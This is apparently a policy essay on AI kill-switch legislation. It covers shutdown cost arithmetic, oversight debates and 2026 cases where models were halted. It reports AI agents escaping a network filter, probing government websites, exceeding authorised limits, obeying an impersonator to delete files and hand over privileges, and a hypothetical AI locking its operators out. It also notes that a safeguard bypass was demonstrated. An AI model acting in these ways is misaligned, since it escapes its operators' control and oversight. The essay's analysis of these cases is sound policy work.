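The incident must also happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Without this exception, a laboratory that deliberately provoked bad behaviour to study it could receive a shutdown order. But the Hugging Face intrusion, which the bill's sponsors cite in support of the bill, began inside such a test and involved a model that OpenAI hadn't released, according to Broadband Breakfast. The bill might therefore not cover that intrusion. A better exception would end when a test starts affecting computers that aren't part of it.

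The Secretary could not order a halt merely because a disaster seemed likely, since the incident must already have occurred. The California panel would allow earlier action if a catastrophe is imminent and the developer can't or won't prevent it.

After a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the model within days, before anyone had established the cause. It was the last of the world's main aviation regulators to do so. The aircraft could fly again only after their operators had completed a specified list of corrections. Grounding the model early, on preliminary evidence, was easier to justify because the FAA then set out the conditions for lifting the order.

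A simple calculation shows why the ending matters. Suppose a shutdown costs a model's users $10 million a day, and it prevents a disaster that would cost H and has a probability p of happening otherwise. A shutdown lasting d days is worth ordering if

p × H > d × $10 million.

If H is $500 million, a one-day halt is justified when the chance of disaster is above 2%. A 19-day halt, about as long as the one that followed the June order, is justified only when the chance is above 38%. So an official with weak evidence can reasonably order a short pause while people investigate, but needs better evidence to extend it. But if H is $50 billion, a 19-day halt is justified at about 0.4%. Much of the disagreement about stop powers is probably about the size of H.

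The text Lieu published in July sets no time limit for an emergency order and no conditions for lifting it. A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, that would count as a refusal. The company could also ask a federal appeals court to review the order. An automatic expiry date would be better, because the government would have to justify continuing the shutdown.

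Some dangers never produce a single clear incident. Perez describes an assistant that drifts beyond its task one reasonable step at a time. No individual step would justify a halt, so the case for halting has to rest on the whole sequence. In one experiment he cites, a monitor predicted 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. Warnings from such a monitor could justify an early pause at the wholesaler, if it doesn't raise too many false alarms.

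### Whose knowledge counts?

The people best placed to notice a danger often can't stop it. In one of Perez's hypothetical cases, an AI agent lets an internet-connected oven overheat while the only person in the kitchen is a child, who can't stop it without an account. A plain switch on the oven would let the child turn it off.

People who raise an alarm can't always tell whether anybody has heard it. On the London Underground, a passenger alarm pulled between stations alerts the driver, who decides where to stop. In 2013, passengers pulled the alarm when a carriage filled with smoke at Holland Park station. The alarm worked as designed, but they could see no response and couldn't open the doors, so about thirteen of them, including children, climbed out onto the track. People who challenge an AI system also need a response, because without one they may take risks of their own or give up.

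Under the AI Kill Switch Act, only the company that receives an order could ask for it to be reconsidered. A hospital or bank that relies on the model could not, even though it would know much more about how a shutdown would affect its patients or customers.

The authorities also need information from sources other than the developer. The California panel recommends independent auditors, and suggests that the state assign them to companies instead of letting companies hire them. A staff member of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told the state senate that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. Moran has separately introduced a bill that would make developers report safety incidents, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026).

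Many rules rely on the knowledge of one person who supervises the system. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), a survey of 41 policies, Ben Green argues that people mostly can't do what these policies ask, such as spotting an algorithm's mistakes. He says the policies therefore give a false sense of security, which makes faulty systems look acceptable and lets agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility by pointing to the person in charge.

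Green would replace them with what he calls *institutional oversight*. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. The public would then have to be able to review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. Under this rule, the Australian government would have had to defend income averaging before it sent the first Robodebt letter, and someone would probably have asked how averaging would affect people who work for only half the year.

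In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price share Green's doubts but draw different conclusions. They accept that combining a person with a machine can bring out the weaknesses of both, but point out that the person may be there for several reasons, such as correcting errors, explaining a decision, or treating someone with dignity. They want lawmakers to state which of these they expect and to regulate the whole arrangement accordingly. A person who is bad at catching errors may still be good at explaining to someone why they lost a benefit.

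Perez replies that a stop doesn't have to involve a human. Certified flight-control systems, for example, can override a pilot. Pilots often fail to stop when they should. They are supposed to abandon an unstable landing approach and go around, but they do so only about 3% of the time.

The Allegheny County hotline also counts against the broadest version of Green's claim, because staff there did correct many of the tool's errors. It still fits his proposal, which asks agencies to show that oversight works in the setting where they plan to use it. But public approval suits a welfare agency better than a private wholesaler, and approval before adoption doesn't help when a system goes wrong a year later, so somebody still needs the power to stop it.

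### How stops began and ended in 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It also gave a small group of organisations the same model with some safeguards lifted, under the name Claude Mythos 5. In the public version, classifiers (programs that sort requests by topic) sent any request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to a weaker model.

Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off both models from all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. The government cited a demonstrated method of bypassing the safeguards but disclosed no specific national security finding. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had similar abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm.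 It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts".

Perez notes that the order is unpublished and its legal basis unstated, which makes it hard to contest. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the government has enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent framework for when to use it. The AI Kill Switch Act probably wouldn't have authorised this order either, since a way round the safeguards doesn't clearly count as a covered incident if it causes no harm.

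Access to Fable 5 returned in stages. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the demonstrated method, and worldwide access resumed on 1 July. Perez thinks current rules for stopping AI almost entirely omit this kind of staged return based on evidence.

OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 in the same weeks. The government asked it to, relying on voluntary agreements, and OpenAI complied under protest.

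Later in the year, OpenAI stopped some of its own work. In August it announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it describes in *Path to Astra* (2026). On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a network filter and sent queries to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other tool-based training, evaluation and use of its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. A few days later, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

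| What stopped | Who decided | Evidence | Who could contest it | What allowed work to resume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | The Commerce Department; Anthropic extended the cut-off to everyone | A demonstrated way round the safeguards | Anthropic objected publicly, but had no published order to appeal against | A classifier that blocked the method |
| Release of GPT-5.6, June | OpenAI, at the government's request | Government concern about cybersecurity | OpenAI, which could legally have refused | OpenAI released the model in July |
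| Some of OpenAI's training, August | OpenAI | The Hugging Face intrusion and the growing cyber abilities of its models | No formal route for outsiders | OpenAI's own decision |
| Work with tools on OpenAI's most capable models, September | OpenAI | Agents that got past network controls | No formal route for outsiders | OpenAI's confidence in additional safeguards |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | OpenAI | Internal safety tests | No formal route for outsiders | No public condition |

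OpenAI had much better evidence about its own models than the Commerce Department had about Anthropic's, and it could act as soon as it found a problem. But it decides when the danger has passed, and it loses money every day it waits. A company in this position could publish its restart conditions in advance and let an independent evaluator confirm that it has met them.

### What a wrong or abused stop costs

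A government can halt far more than the danger requires. After an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in 2010, the US Department of the Interior suspended deepwater drilling for six months. A court blocked the suspension because the department had assumed that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department then withdrew the suspension and issued another with the same effect. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, two drilling companies later went bankrupt, and roughly 60,000 jobs were lost, according to one estimate that Perez cites. A government that switched off a widely used AI model because of one faulty agent would be making a similar assumption about every other agent running on it.

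Stopping a system can also be dangerous. In July 2013, firefighters in Quebec put out a fire on a parked locomotive and shut it down, as the railway had instructed. The engine had been maintaining the pressure in the train's air brakes. The pressure leaked away, and the train rolled downhill into the town of Lac-Mégantic, where it derailed and killed 47 people.

This matters most for AI in essential services. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the question of how businesses would carry on after a shutdown. That depends largely on how they have prepared. If the model behind both wholesalers' agents were shut down for 19 days, Leeds would pay its suppliers by hand and fall behind, while Bristol might not be able to pay anyone. The AI Kill Switch Act would make the department consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes its rules,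 and it could require developers to arrange backups. But a developer can't keep its customers' staff practised at working without the model, so firms that provide water, power or medical care need their own way to operate without it.

Strangers may also misuse a stop switch. In a test of AI agents on a public messaging platform, someone changed his display name to match that of an agent's owner, and the agent followed his instructions to shut itself down, delete its files and hand over its administrative privileges. People also misuse openly accessible controls on trains with human drivers. One British train operator recorded 219 malicious uses of its emergency alarms in a single year.

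Officials could abuse the power too. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Reason (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026) that the government is very unlikely to be able to stop an intrusion quickly under the bill, and far more likely to misuse it. He also expects companies to meet the legal minimum and then stop competing on safety. Frazier (*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, 2026) warns that lawmakers haven't made clear who may use the switch, what it turns off, or when its use is justified.

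A shutdown order may also come too late. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) describes a hypothetical AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked its operators out. Ordering them to shut it down would achieve nothing, although a cloud provider might still be able to cut the power.

Supporters of the bill reply that no law currently guarantees that the largest developers can shut down their systems. According to one endorsement from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, developers who can stop their agents will also win customers whom their competitors can't. That may well be true of customers such as banks, but it supports having a switch, and most of the objections concern who else may use it.

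The objections are therefore strongest against orders that are broad, secret or open-ended. They are weaker against a duty to build and test a stop, because that gives officials no new power over a running system. They are also weaker against narrow orders. In 2023, for example, US regulators addressed a fault in the driver-assistance software of about two million Teslas through a recall carried out by remote update. The update added warnings and restrictions without taking any cars off the road.
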